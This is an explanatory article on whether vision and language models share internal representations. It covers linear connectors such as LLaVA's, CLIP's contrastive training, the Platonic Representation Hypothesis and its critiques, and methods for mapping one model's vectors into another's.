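# Translating the representations shared by vision and language models into human-readable concepts

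## What connects a vision model to a language model?

A vision model is a neural network that processes images, and a language model is one that processes text and predicts how it continues. Both compute with long lists of unlabeled numbers. In the early 2020s, researchers found that a small trained component can connect the two. With it, a language model previously trained only on text can caption photographs and answer questions about them. The ease of connecting them suggests that the two models arrange their numbers in partly similar ways. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, ask whether they can translate any shared structure into concepts that a person can read.

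### Vectors, layers and tokens

A neural network transforms its input in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it represents each part of the input as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, often a few thousand of them. This vector is the part's representation at that layer, which many papers call an "activation". A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so any two representations in that space have a distance between them, and a direction leads from one to the other. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer turns incoming vectors into outgoing ones. Freezing a model means keeping its weights fixed while training something else.

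A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 32,000 entries. The language model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through its layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so that "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". From the last layer, the model computes each vocabulary entry's probability of being the next token. Only the table lookup requires words, so the layers can also process vectors computed from images, as long as they have the right length.

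### One photograph, step by step

Suppose the photograph shows a squirrel. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) combined the image network BEiT with the language model GPT-J to build one of the simplest systems that could caption it. BEiT is the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into vectors. It divides the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side, and outputs a vector vᵢ of dᵥ = 1,024 numbers for each patch. BEiT also uses attention, so the vector for a patch of tail can hold information about the rest of the squirrel.

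GPT-J works with vectors of d = 4,096 numbers, so the patch vectors do not fit. A connector converts them:

pᵢ = proj(vᵢ)

In this system proj is a single linear layer, a matrix of 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns with about 4.2 million trained weights, and the same matrix acts on every patch. Its outputs are the visual tokens. The system places them before the embeddings eⱼ of some text, here the words "A picture of", and the language model receives one sequence:

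[p₁, …, p₁₉₆, e₁, …, e_T]

Every item in the sequence is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and each layer of the language model applies the same weights to all the items. The model then generates the caption one token at a time. The visual tokens are still not words, because the embedding table assigns a single point to each vocabulary entry and a visual token can lie between those points or far from them.

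The matrix gets its values from images with captions. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in a form equivalent to this:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, image)

The sum runs over the tokens yₜ of the caption. L is small when the language model gives a high probability to each token of the real caption, given the image and the caption so far. Training calculates how L would change with each of the connector's weights, working backward through the frozen language model, and adjusts those weights to reduce L. The procedure doesn't specify which patch contains the squirrel or where its visual token should lie.

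### Three kinds of shared representation

People use "shared representation" for three different situations. One is a joint embedding space, created deliberately through training. The best-known example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained its image encoder and text encoder together from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs. The encoders turn each image and each text into a single vector of the same length.

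Take a batch of N pairs, with aᵢ the vector of image i and bⱼ the vector of text j. CLIP scores every possible pairing, N × N of them, as sᵢⱼ = c · cos(aᵢ, bⱼ). The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles, and c is a learned scale. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The left-hand logarithm rewards picking the right text for image i from all N texts, and the right-hand one rewards picking the right image for text i. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Matching images and texts point in similar directions in CLIP because it was trained with this loss.

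A connector between two frozen models differs from CLIP's joint training because it maps image vectors into a space learned from text alone. The two approaches overlap in practice, since many systems use CLIP's image encoder as their vision model. Even then, the connector usually receives patch vectors from an earlier point in the encoder, before CLIP condenses them into the single vector that its loss compares with texts.

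A vision model and a language model might also have similar representations even if they were trained separately. For example, the vision model might place images of squirrels nearer to rabbits than to buses, and the language model might do the same with the words. How far this happens has to be measured, and is disputed. Such a similarity would help explain why simple connectors work, but a working connector is weaker evidence for the similarity than it looks, as the connector's history shows.

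### From Frozen to LLaVA

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes Frozen, a system built at DeepMind. The team froze a language model with 7 billion weights and trained an image network from scratch to supply it with two vectors of 4,096 numbers per image. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, Frozen answered 29.5% correctly with no worked examples in its prompt and 38.2% with four. A control trained with blacked-out images scored 26.2% and 33.3%, so most of Frozen's score came from the language model guessing likely answers. Training the language model as well lowered the scores to 24.0% and 29.2%. These results show that an unmodified language model can use image vectors. But the image network was trained entirely on feedback from the language model, so they don't show that two separately trained models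 fit together.

Merullo and colleagues closed that gap by freezing both sides and training only the matrix between them. They compared three vision encoders with different amounts of language in their past. BEiT had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, without labels. NF-ResNet-50 had learned to sort images into named classes, and CLIP had learned from captions. The researchers then had each system caption photographs of 50 kinds of animal and counted how often the caption named the right one:

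| Vision encoder | Language in its training | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | full captions | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | class names | 43% |
| BEiT | none | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights | none | 0.4% |

When a caption from BEiT named the wrong animal, that animal was on average as close to the right one, in a standard taxonomy of word meanings, as CLIP's wrong guesses were. For example, a squirrel might be called a rabbit but probably not a whale.

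Merullo and colleagues also tested a BEiT that had been further trained on image classification. This raised its score on NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. The network design was the same, so the gain came from the class labels. Much of the fit between vision and language models therefore seems to come from language already used to train the vision model. Some of the fit must have another source, because plain BEiT scored 18.9 without the labels, while a BEiT with random weights scored only 4.4.

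LLaVA made the approach popular. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues joined CLIP's image encoder to the chat model Vicuna with a single matrix. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and likened this to "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". They then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. The finished chatbot therefore doesn't use a frozen language model, although the tutorial notes *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) report that training the matrix alone, for longer, was enough for the chat demonstration. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presents the next version, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and achieved better results.

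### Connectors in current models

Connectors have stayed small. The one in *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) turns vectors of 1,152 numbers into vectors of 2,048 and has about 13.1 million of the model's 1,055 million weights, a little over 1%. Many systems also shorten the visual sequence before it reaches the language model. Gemma-3-4B, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines, pools 4,096 patches into 256 visual tokens.

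Developers now often freeze the vision encoder and language model only for the first stage of training. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all parts together on some two trillion more. Besides passing image vectors in at the input, Qwen3-VL adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. One reason to train all the parts is that freezing a text-only language model seems to limit what it can do with images, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026). But joint training also makes the evidence for shared representations harder to interpret, because it may be the reason a visual token resembles a word. Encoders already trained with language still have an advantage. In the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), training converged more slowly with the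 vision-only encoder DINOv3 than with an encoder already aligned with language.

Some recent models have no separate vision model to connect. Most of the Gemma 4 family has a vision encoder, which is frozen during pre-training (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026), but the 12-billion-weight version has none. It takes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels in three colours, 6,912 numbers each, and maps them linearly to tokens of 3,840 numbers (*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026). In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in joining pretrained parts over training on everything from the start.

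Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, found a trade-off in when to add images to training under a fixed data budget. Adding them early protects performance on text, while adding them late favours vision, by a margin that shrinks as models grow. They also estimated that a token of plain text improved caption prediction only about 1.3% as much as a token of caption data. This counts somewhat against the idea that reading text prepares a model for images, though the estimate comes from a small model of about 300 million weights and from short web captions.

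### What a working connector leaves unexplained

Good captions are evidence that usable information reaches the language model, but they are poor evidence about what the vision model's vectors mean. Suppose the connector is linear, with matrix W, and A is any invertible matrix of matching size. Replacing every patch vector vᵢ with Avᵢ and W with WA⁻¹ leaves the visual tokens unchanged, because WA⁻¹Avᵢ = Wvᵢ. The captions and the loss also stay the same, but nearly every number in the vision model's output may change, so a captioning score cannot show what any one of those numbers represents.

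The loss is also computed over the whole caption, to which 196 visual tokens contribute together. The word "squirrel" might depend on one of them or on small contributions from fifty. The near-zero result with random weights rules out that the connector produces the result alone, but a matrix with millions of trained weights can amplify a feature that is barely present in the vision vectors. A feature that matters to the caption may therefore be a minor one for the vision model.

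The language model fills in details that it does not get from the image. Merullo and colleagues warn that a caption mentioning a beach may go on to mention a sandcastle because texts about beaches often do. With four worked examples, their BEiT system answered 31.7% of the VQA questions correctly, compared with 37.0% for the language model with no image. They conclude that it is not well understood how similar the two kinds of model are.

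### Four senses of translation

Reading the vectors requires other methods, which have different aims. The most modest is to name a vector, such as by labeling one visual token "squirrel". Researchers usually check whether people agree that the word fits the image patch. A description in sentences can convey more, such as a grey tail against bark, but it can also contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims about the image or the vector.

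Recovering the vector from its description is much harder. Someone must rebuild the numbers from the words alone, and the error is the distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. Choosing one of 32,000 vocabulary entries conveys about 15 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so a name alone could hardly be enough.

If a direction in the vector stands for "squirrel", we can predict that removing it will make the word disappear from the caption, and that adding it to the tokens of another photograph will make a squirrel appear in that photograph's caption. Deliberately changing the vector in this way is called an intervention.

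A translation can succeed in one sense without succeeding in the others. Krojer and colleagues label visual tokens by finding similar vectors from ordinary sentences, but they acknowledge that they have not studied whether the labels bear on the model's behaviour. A label may describe an image patch correctly even if the language model does not use that part of the vector. Intervening along a direction may have a reliable effect even if nobody has a good word for that direction. A description may also allow the representation to be recovered perfectly but be in a private code that people cannot read.

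## Do separately trained vision and language models organise the world alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on one statistical model of reality, and that similarities between separately trained vision and language models are part of this trend. If so, a concept found in a vision model should have a counterpart in a language model, and one dictionary of concepts might work for both. Later studies mostly confirm that the two kinds of model have something in common, but they disagree about how detailed the similarity is and what produces it.

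### Why the models might converge

The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Here the shadows are images and texts, which come from the same world. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why training might lead different models to represent that world alike. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so a model that has to handle more tasks has fewer options. Larger models can represent more solutions, so they are more likely to reach the best one, if a single best one exists. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions rather than the many complicated ones that fit the same data.

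They add a mathematical argument about an idealised world. Suppose a model learns vectors whose inner products reflect how often two observations a and b occur together:

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is high for a beach and a sandcastle, which occur together more often than they would by chance. If every event in the world has exactly one image and one text, then two images occur together as often as their matching texts, so a vision model and a language model that both learn in this way end up with the same table of inner products.

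Real images and texts don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that a sentence can hardly convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that it is unclear how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that models converge only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

### Counting shared neighbours

Nobody can compare the two models' vectors number by number, because the vectors differ in length and their positions have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead. They took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, ran the images through vision models and ran the captions through language models. For each pair i, let Sᵢ be the k pairs whose images lie closest to image i in the vision model, and let Tᵢ be the k pairs whose captions lie closest to caption i in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour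 score is

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

where n is the number of pairs and |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| counts the pairs on both lists. Take k = 10 and a photograph of a squirrel. If its ten nearest images include a rabbit and a park bench, the captions of those two pictures are among the ten nearest captions, and the lists have nothing else in common, then this photograph contributes 2/10 to the average.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, reran the test with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion weights. The score was 0.135, so on average the two lists shared 1.35 neighbours in ten. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, because each neighbour on one list would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of appearing on the other. The overlap is therefore small but well above chance.

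The evidence for convergence comes from comparing models of different quality. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted web text more accurately tended to score higher with vision models. Better vision models also scored higher with language models. CLIP, which learned from captions, scored higher than the other vision models, but lost some of this advantage after further training on image classification. More detailed captions raised the scores too, as the researchers would expect if missing information limits the match. But the best score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

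They first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise similarities instead of only the closest, and found a very weak trend. They argued that models need not agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Much of the later dispute is about this choice of measure.

### How much similarity is chance?

CKA works as follows. Let the rows of X be one model's n vectors and the rows of Y the other's, with each model's average vector subtracted. Then

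CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two models have the same pattern of similarities, apart from overall scale.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated models can score well on this measure simply because they are large. Suppose that X and Y contain nothing but independent noise with variance 1, and that their vectors have d_x and d_y numbers. The matrix XᵀY/(n − 1) estimates the correlation between every number in one model and every number in the other. All the true correlations are zero, but each estimate misses zero by a little, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). Since there are d_x × d_y estimates, the expected sum of squares is

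d_x d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 samples and vectors of 768 and 4,096 numbers, this comes to about 3,075 instead of zero. After the division in the CKA formula, the chance score grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of vector length to sample size, so wider models look more alike. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on vector length.

Comparing models with more layers also inflates scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers should match, so they often follow Huh and colleagues in scoring every pair of vision and language layers and reporting the highest score. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 scores will be above the typical score even if all the similarities are due to chance.

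Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring chance directly. They shuffle the captions, so that image 1 might go with caption 560, and apply the same shuffle to every layer. They then score all the layer pairings again and keep the highest score. Many such shuffles show what scores arise when there is no real relationship. From these they take a threshold τ that only about 5% of chance results exceed, and convert the original score s into

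s_cal = max[ (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

For example, if τ were 0.02, a score of 0.135 would become 0.117. A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 images and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues had chosen, stayed near 0.85. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give another reason to distrust raw CKA scores. Working only with language models, they found a higher average CKA between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612).

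A version of CKA that considers only short distances also showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly share neighbours, but not the distances to them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things. Shared neighbours would still allow some translation into human-readable concepts. If an image's neighbours in the vision model are mostly squirrels, and the matching captions are neighbours in the language model, a person can give both groups the same name. But differences in degree, such as how much more one animal resembles a squirrel than another does, may not be the same in both models.

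### Closer neighbours in larger collections

In a set of 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the set contains only one other car, both models would match a picture of a car to that one for lack of a closer match. With millions of images, the vision model might match the picture to a car in the same pose, while the language model might match its caption to one about the same make of car.

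Koepke and colleagues tested this by adding images and captions to the collection, but still looked up neighbours for the original 1,024. With 15 million items, the score of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. The score expected by chance also falls as the collection grows, to below one in a million for k = 10, so the remaining overlap isn't accidental. But two models with the same representation would share their neighbours in a collection of any size. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the decline reflects a difference between vision and language as well as a harder test.

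The score stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection. In a collection of 15 million, the 1% nearest to a photograph of a squirrel is 150,000 images, which may be enough to include most small furry animals. The original test also used about 1% of its collection, ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original test measured agreement on broad categories.

They read Gröger and colleagues' results in the same way. The "local" neighbourhoods that survived calibration also contained ten items out of 1,024, which they don't consider really local. The nearest-neighbour score and CKA would then both measure the same coarse overlap. The calibration still shows that the overlap is real and grows with capability, but this reading weakens the claim that the models share fine detail.

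Images and captions don't pair off one to one, and this can affect the scores. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 12 generated images for each text, the scores fell, even though any image made from the right text counted as a match. An image's nearest neighbour was now often another image of the same text, while the text's nearest neighbour was a different text. A version of the score whose neighbourhoods adapted to the density of the data stayed stable. Low scores on such data therefore don't prove that the models organise the world differently.

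To find out what the models share, the team used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words. They computed each model's distances between all pairs of items, then measured how well two models' rankings of those distances correlated. The correlation was about 0.82 between vision models from different families. Between a vision model and a language model, it was only 51–58% of the level between vision models. Longer descriptions raised the correlation up to 100–250 words and then made little difference, so missing detail in the descriptions doesn't fully explain the gap.

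When the researchers kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, the correlation between vision and language was 0.75. With all directions it fell to 0.55. Models of the same kind agreed on the additional directions, so these were not noise. Within single classes, however, pairs of a vision and a language model reached 77–85% of the agreement found among vision models, so the two kinds of model apparently share some fine detail as well as broad categories. These results suggest that an entry for "car" is more likely to work in a common dictionary than one for a particular pose.

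Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continues by comparing 55 language models. Among recent models, those with higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests were no longer more similar to DINOv2. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by text prediction or a commonsense test. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, so poor captions are a plausible cause of the apparent plateau. The same paper also supports the finding that vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than models of the same kind are.

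### Shared relations, different distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that this comparison mixes up two questions, one about scale and one about distance, and they vary the two separately.

Their global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all n items. The score is the share of the n − 1 links that the two models' trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths. On the same 204 model pairs, this score rose with model capability even after calibration, and its rank correlation with the mutual nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that models share relations across the whole collection, not only in small neighbourhoods.

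To bring distances back in, they give each shared link a weight:

w = exp( −|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ )

D_X and D_Y are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its value at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. Averaged over all model pairs, the nearest-neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value at these settings. The spanning-tree score fell almost identically.

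Any stricter rule would lower the scores, so the fall alone is weak evidence. The trend with capability also flattened, which is stronger evidence. More capable models increasingly have the same links, but there is much less evidence that they increasingly agree on how long those links are.

The claim about global structure is weaker than it first appears, because the spanning-tree score mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score for k = 1. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), these links make up about 88% of those that vision and language models share. The other shared links are more common than expected by chance, but don't clearly increase with model size. This objection doesn't undermine the distinction between relations and distances, which You and colleagues also found with ordinary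 neighbourhoods.

### A theorem about training pairs

All these studies compare finished models. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, ask what kind of training would make two models match in the first place. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns from positive pairs, which are inputs that should have similar vectors. In the simplest case, its training loss is

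L(f) = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over positive pairs + Ω(f)

The first term pulls the vectors of a pair together, and Ω stops the encoder f from giving every input the same vector.

Imagine a world with a finite number of states z. Each state produces one image g₁(z) and one caption g₂(z), and no two states share an image or a caption. One JEPA learns from the images and another from the captions. Their positive pairs connect the same states equally often, so if photographs of a squirrel and a rabbit form a pair, their captions do too. The two encoders then face the same problem in different notation, because both losses depend only on which vector each state gets. If the problem has a single best solution h, apart from rotations, both encoders arrive at it:

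f₁(g₁(z)) = Q₁ h(z) and f₂(g₂(z)) = Q₂ h(z)

Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations, so a single rotation maps one model's vectors onto the other's. This result is the Platonic Representation Theorem, and its proof is short because its assumptions are strong. Balestriero and LeCun's proof that the solution is unique covers a simplified loss, not the one in their experiments, and they acknowledge that no experiment meets all the conditions. They also prove that when the positive pairs differ between images and texts, the size of that difference limits the mismatch between the two spaces.

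A caption reflects its author's choice of words as well as the scene, and a photograph also reflects the camera angle. When two people describe the same scene in different words, recording the wording doesn't help an encoder match their captions. Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs good views. Two altered copies of the same caption share wording too, so an encoder trained on these bad views can use part of its vector to record wording, which no rotation can match to anything in an image.

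They argue that language models have the same handicap. For a context c and the token y that follows it, the loss of next-token prediction is

−log p(y | c) = −h(c) · w_y + log Σᵥ exp( h(c) · wᵥ )

The first term pulls the context's vector h(c) towards the vector w_y of the next token, and the sum over the vocabulary keeps it from moving towards every token at once. This objective has the form of a JEPA whose positive pair is a text and its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject. The vectors for two descriptions of the same squirrel move closer together only through chains of contexts with the same next word, and common words such as "the" also link descriptions of unrelated scenes. A language model would therefore need a lot of text before its vectors reflected scenes more than phrasing.

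Balestriero and LeCun present this explanation as a heuristic, but they show that next-token prediction determines the vectors at best up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch a space as well as rotate it. Stretching changes distances, which may partly explain why You and colleagues found so little agreement on distances.

### Testing the theorem at scale

To isolate the effect of the pairs, Balestriero and LeCun trained a 33-million-weight text encoder in three ways. They used the same captions each time, five for each of 29,000 photographs, and always compared the encoder with DINOv2. They also estimated what share of each encoder's vector depends on the scene rather than the wording, and used that share to calculate the smallest error that any rotation onto DINOv2's vectors could achieve. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and 64 means no relationship.

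| Training of the text encoder | Mutual nearest-neighbour score | Share that the scene determines | Smallest possible error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different captions of one image | 0.232 | 80% | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| Altered copies of one caption | 0.132 | 66% | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.122 | 61% | 25.1 | 40.3 |

The ranking matches the prediction. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same image in one text raised its score only to 0.132, so the gain depends on how the encoder uses the pair. But the measured errors are well above the theoretical minimum, so wording explains only part of the mismatch. DINOv2 may contribute to the rest, since it learns from crops of single photographs and is a bad-view model by the same definition.

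The researchers then trained an encoder with 109 million weights on texts about web images. With good views, it scored 0.109 on the original Wikipedia test after 21.6 million training samples. Next-token prediction required 900 million samples, 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. The ratio is 14 when counted in tokens, because each good-view sample contains three texts. After 900 million samples, the good-view encoder scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times its size. One additional run with a different setting scored only 0.121, and the average over all four runs was 0.168.

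They also fitted a formula for how often a rotated image vector lies closest to the correct caption among 1,000:

R = a + d log M + b log( 1 + q^α M^β N^γ / c )

M is the number of training samples, N is the number of different images they describe, q is the share of good views, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted the results of 85 new runs with a typical error of 0.0093, about the same as the gap between two runs that differ only in their random starting point. It overestimated the result of much longer training, predicting 0.455 when the actual value was 0.418.

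Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge a weakness in their comparison with large language models. An image captioner that relies on CLIP wrote two of the three texts for each web image, so the encoder indirectly benefited from a model trained on images with text. In a smaller experiment, replacing those texts with a paraphrase made without any image lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. This doesn't affect the comparison between training methods, which all used the same texts. A follow-up, *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), describes an automatic search for good views. It reports that an encoder of the same size, trained only on Wikipedia text, matched DINOv2 better than every language model tested, the largest of which had 284 billion weights. If that result holds up, captions from an image model are not essential.

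These scores come from the 1,024-item test, so Koepke and colleagues' objection applies to them too. They show that training on the right pairs produces more agreement about broad neighbourhoods. In a more demanding test, the good-view encoder found the exact caption among 1,000 for about 48% of the photographs, though 1,000 captions is still a small collection.

### A captioner with one rotation

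If two spaces match up to a rotation, a decoder that turns text vectors into sentences should also work on rotated image vectors. Balestriero and LeCun trained such a decoder on text alone to rebuild each caption from its good-view vector. They added strong noise to the vectors during training to prepare the decoder for imperfect matches. They then passed photographs through frozen image encoders and applied a single rotation to the resulting vectors. Only the rotation was fitted on images with captions, using 30,000 pairs.

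Their best system had a CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human captions, of 0.838 on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Comparable captioners built on CLIP, which learned from far more image-text pairs, reached about 0.92. In an earlier version of the system, a random rotation scored 0.038, so the decoder was not scoring well just by producing plausible captions.

The team also replaced the rotation with an unrestricted linear map, like the connector that Merullo and colleagues trained. The linear map did slightly better than the rotation on the photo collection that supplied the 30,000 pairs (0.531 against 0.504), but clearly worse on COCO (0.635 against 0.802). Its extra freedom helped it fit the first collection but made it generalise less well, which is good evidence that the two spaces have a similar shape.

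The "one rotation" has about 1.9 million adjustable numbers in the best system, so the link is less simple than the phrase suggests. The match is also far from exact. After rotation, the cosine between an image's vector and its caption's vector averaged about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees, while unrelated vectors in such a space would typically be close to 90 degrees apart. The rotated vector has enough information for the decoder to describe a surfer riding a wave, but most of its direction doesn't match the vector of any particular caption.

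### From shared neighbours to shared concepts

Even a perfect match between two spaces wouldn't show which concepts they contain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a version of the disjunction problem from philosophy. Suppose a region of the space responds to squirrels and also to chipmunks seen from far away. It could represent squirrels and sometimes respond to chipmunks by mistake, or it could represent anything small with a bushy tail. If both models have the same region, their similarity score is the same under either interpretation. The paper suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

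Models with similar representations can use them differently. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier on one language model's vectors to predict whether the model's answer to a reasoning problem was correct. When applied to other language models, the classifier was right 66% of the time, slightly more than the 62.9% from always guessing the more frequent outcome. Removing the relevant part of the vectors changed only 1.5–5.5% of the models' answers. A feature may therefore be readable in several models but have little influence on any of them.

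Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, therefore compared directions by their effects. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's vector space that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation that maps these directions from the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, using 1,446 words that did not include "dog" or "elephant". When they added the rotated difference between Llama's "dog" and "elephant" directions to the vectors for the patches of a dog photograph, Qwen3-VL's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant".

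Qwen3-VL was trained on images and text together, which could explain why the directions fit. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers trained without text. A rotation fitted on nearly 600 class names mapped a language model's directions for other classes into the classifiers, where they raised the score of the intended class above almost all others. Mapping directions from the classifiers into the language model also worked. This is stronger evidence for shared concepts than overlapping neighbourhoods, because the directions have names and predictable effects in both kinds of model. However, the concepts came partly from people, who had chosen and named the 1,000 categories used to label the classifiers' training images.

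## Can one model's vectors be converted into another's?

Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between the spaces of a language model and a vision-language model, which let them transfer a direction for "elephant" from the first to the second. Fitting such a map is easy with known pairs of matching vectors, such as those of a photograph and its caption. Without known pairs it is much harder, though recent methods work for everyday photographs. A converted vector is still a list of numbers, so conversion does not by itself make it readable to people.

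### Fitting a map to known pairs

Suppose that n items have a vector in each of two models. Put the first model's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the second model's in the same rows of Y, with each model's average vector subtracted. The least-squares method finds the matrix W that minimises the total squared error

‖XW − Y‖²

If XᵀX is invertible, the least-squares map from X to Y is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. This map can stretch the space as well as rotate it, so it can overfit when there are few pairs. If X has 500 independent rows of 768 numbers, some W reproduces every row of Y exactly, even after the rows of Y are shuffled. A good fit to the training pairs is then no evidence that the two models' vectors correspond, so researchers test the map on held-out pairs.

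The orthogonal Procrustes problem allows only rotations and reflections, which are the matrices Q with QᵀQ = I. They preserve all lengths and angles, so the fit can be close only if the two sets of vectors already have nearly the same shape. Expanding the squared error gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first two terms don't depend on Q, so the best Q makes the trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition splits XᵀY into USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has non-negative numbers sᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

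tr(QᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(ZS) = Σᵢ sᵢzᵢᵢ, with Z = VᵀQᵀU

Z is also orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix, and this gives the solution:

Q = UVᵀ

A computer can calculate the conversion in one step, without gradual training. If one model's vectors are longer, researchers usually compress them first by keeping only the directions along which they vary most.

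### From pictures to words

*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2024) used this solution to map 14 vision models into the spaces of 14 language models. Each concept had one vector per model, averaged over more than 100 images for vision models and over Wikipedia sentences containing the word for language models. The main test used 5,942 picture categories outside the 1,000 on which the vision models had been trained. The researchers fitted the map on 70% of these categories. For each of the others, they looked up the words nearest to the mapped vector among 79,059 candidates.

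The best combination was the image classifier ResNet-152 with the language model OPT-30B. The right word was among the nearest 100 for 64.1% of the concepts, compared with 0.15% by chance, but it was the nearest for only about one in twenty. A control that replaced the language model's vectors with just each word's length and frequency scored at most 0.6%, so the result doesn't come from matching common words with common objects. Larger language models did better. MAE, a vision model that learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, reached about 55%, so class labels can explain only part of the match.

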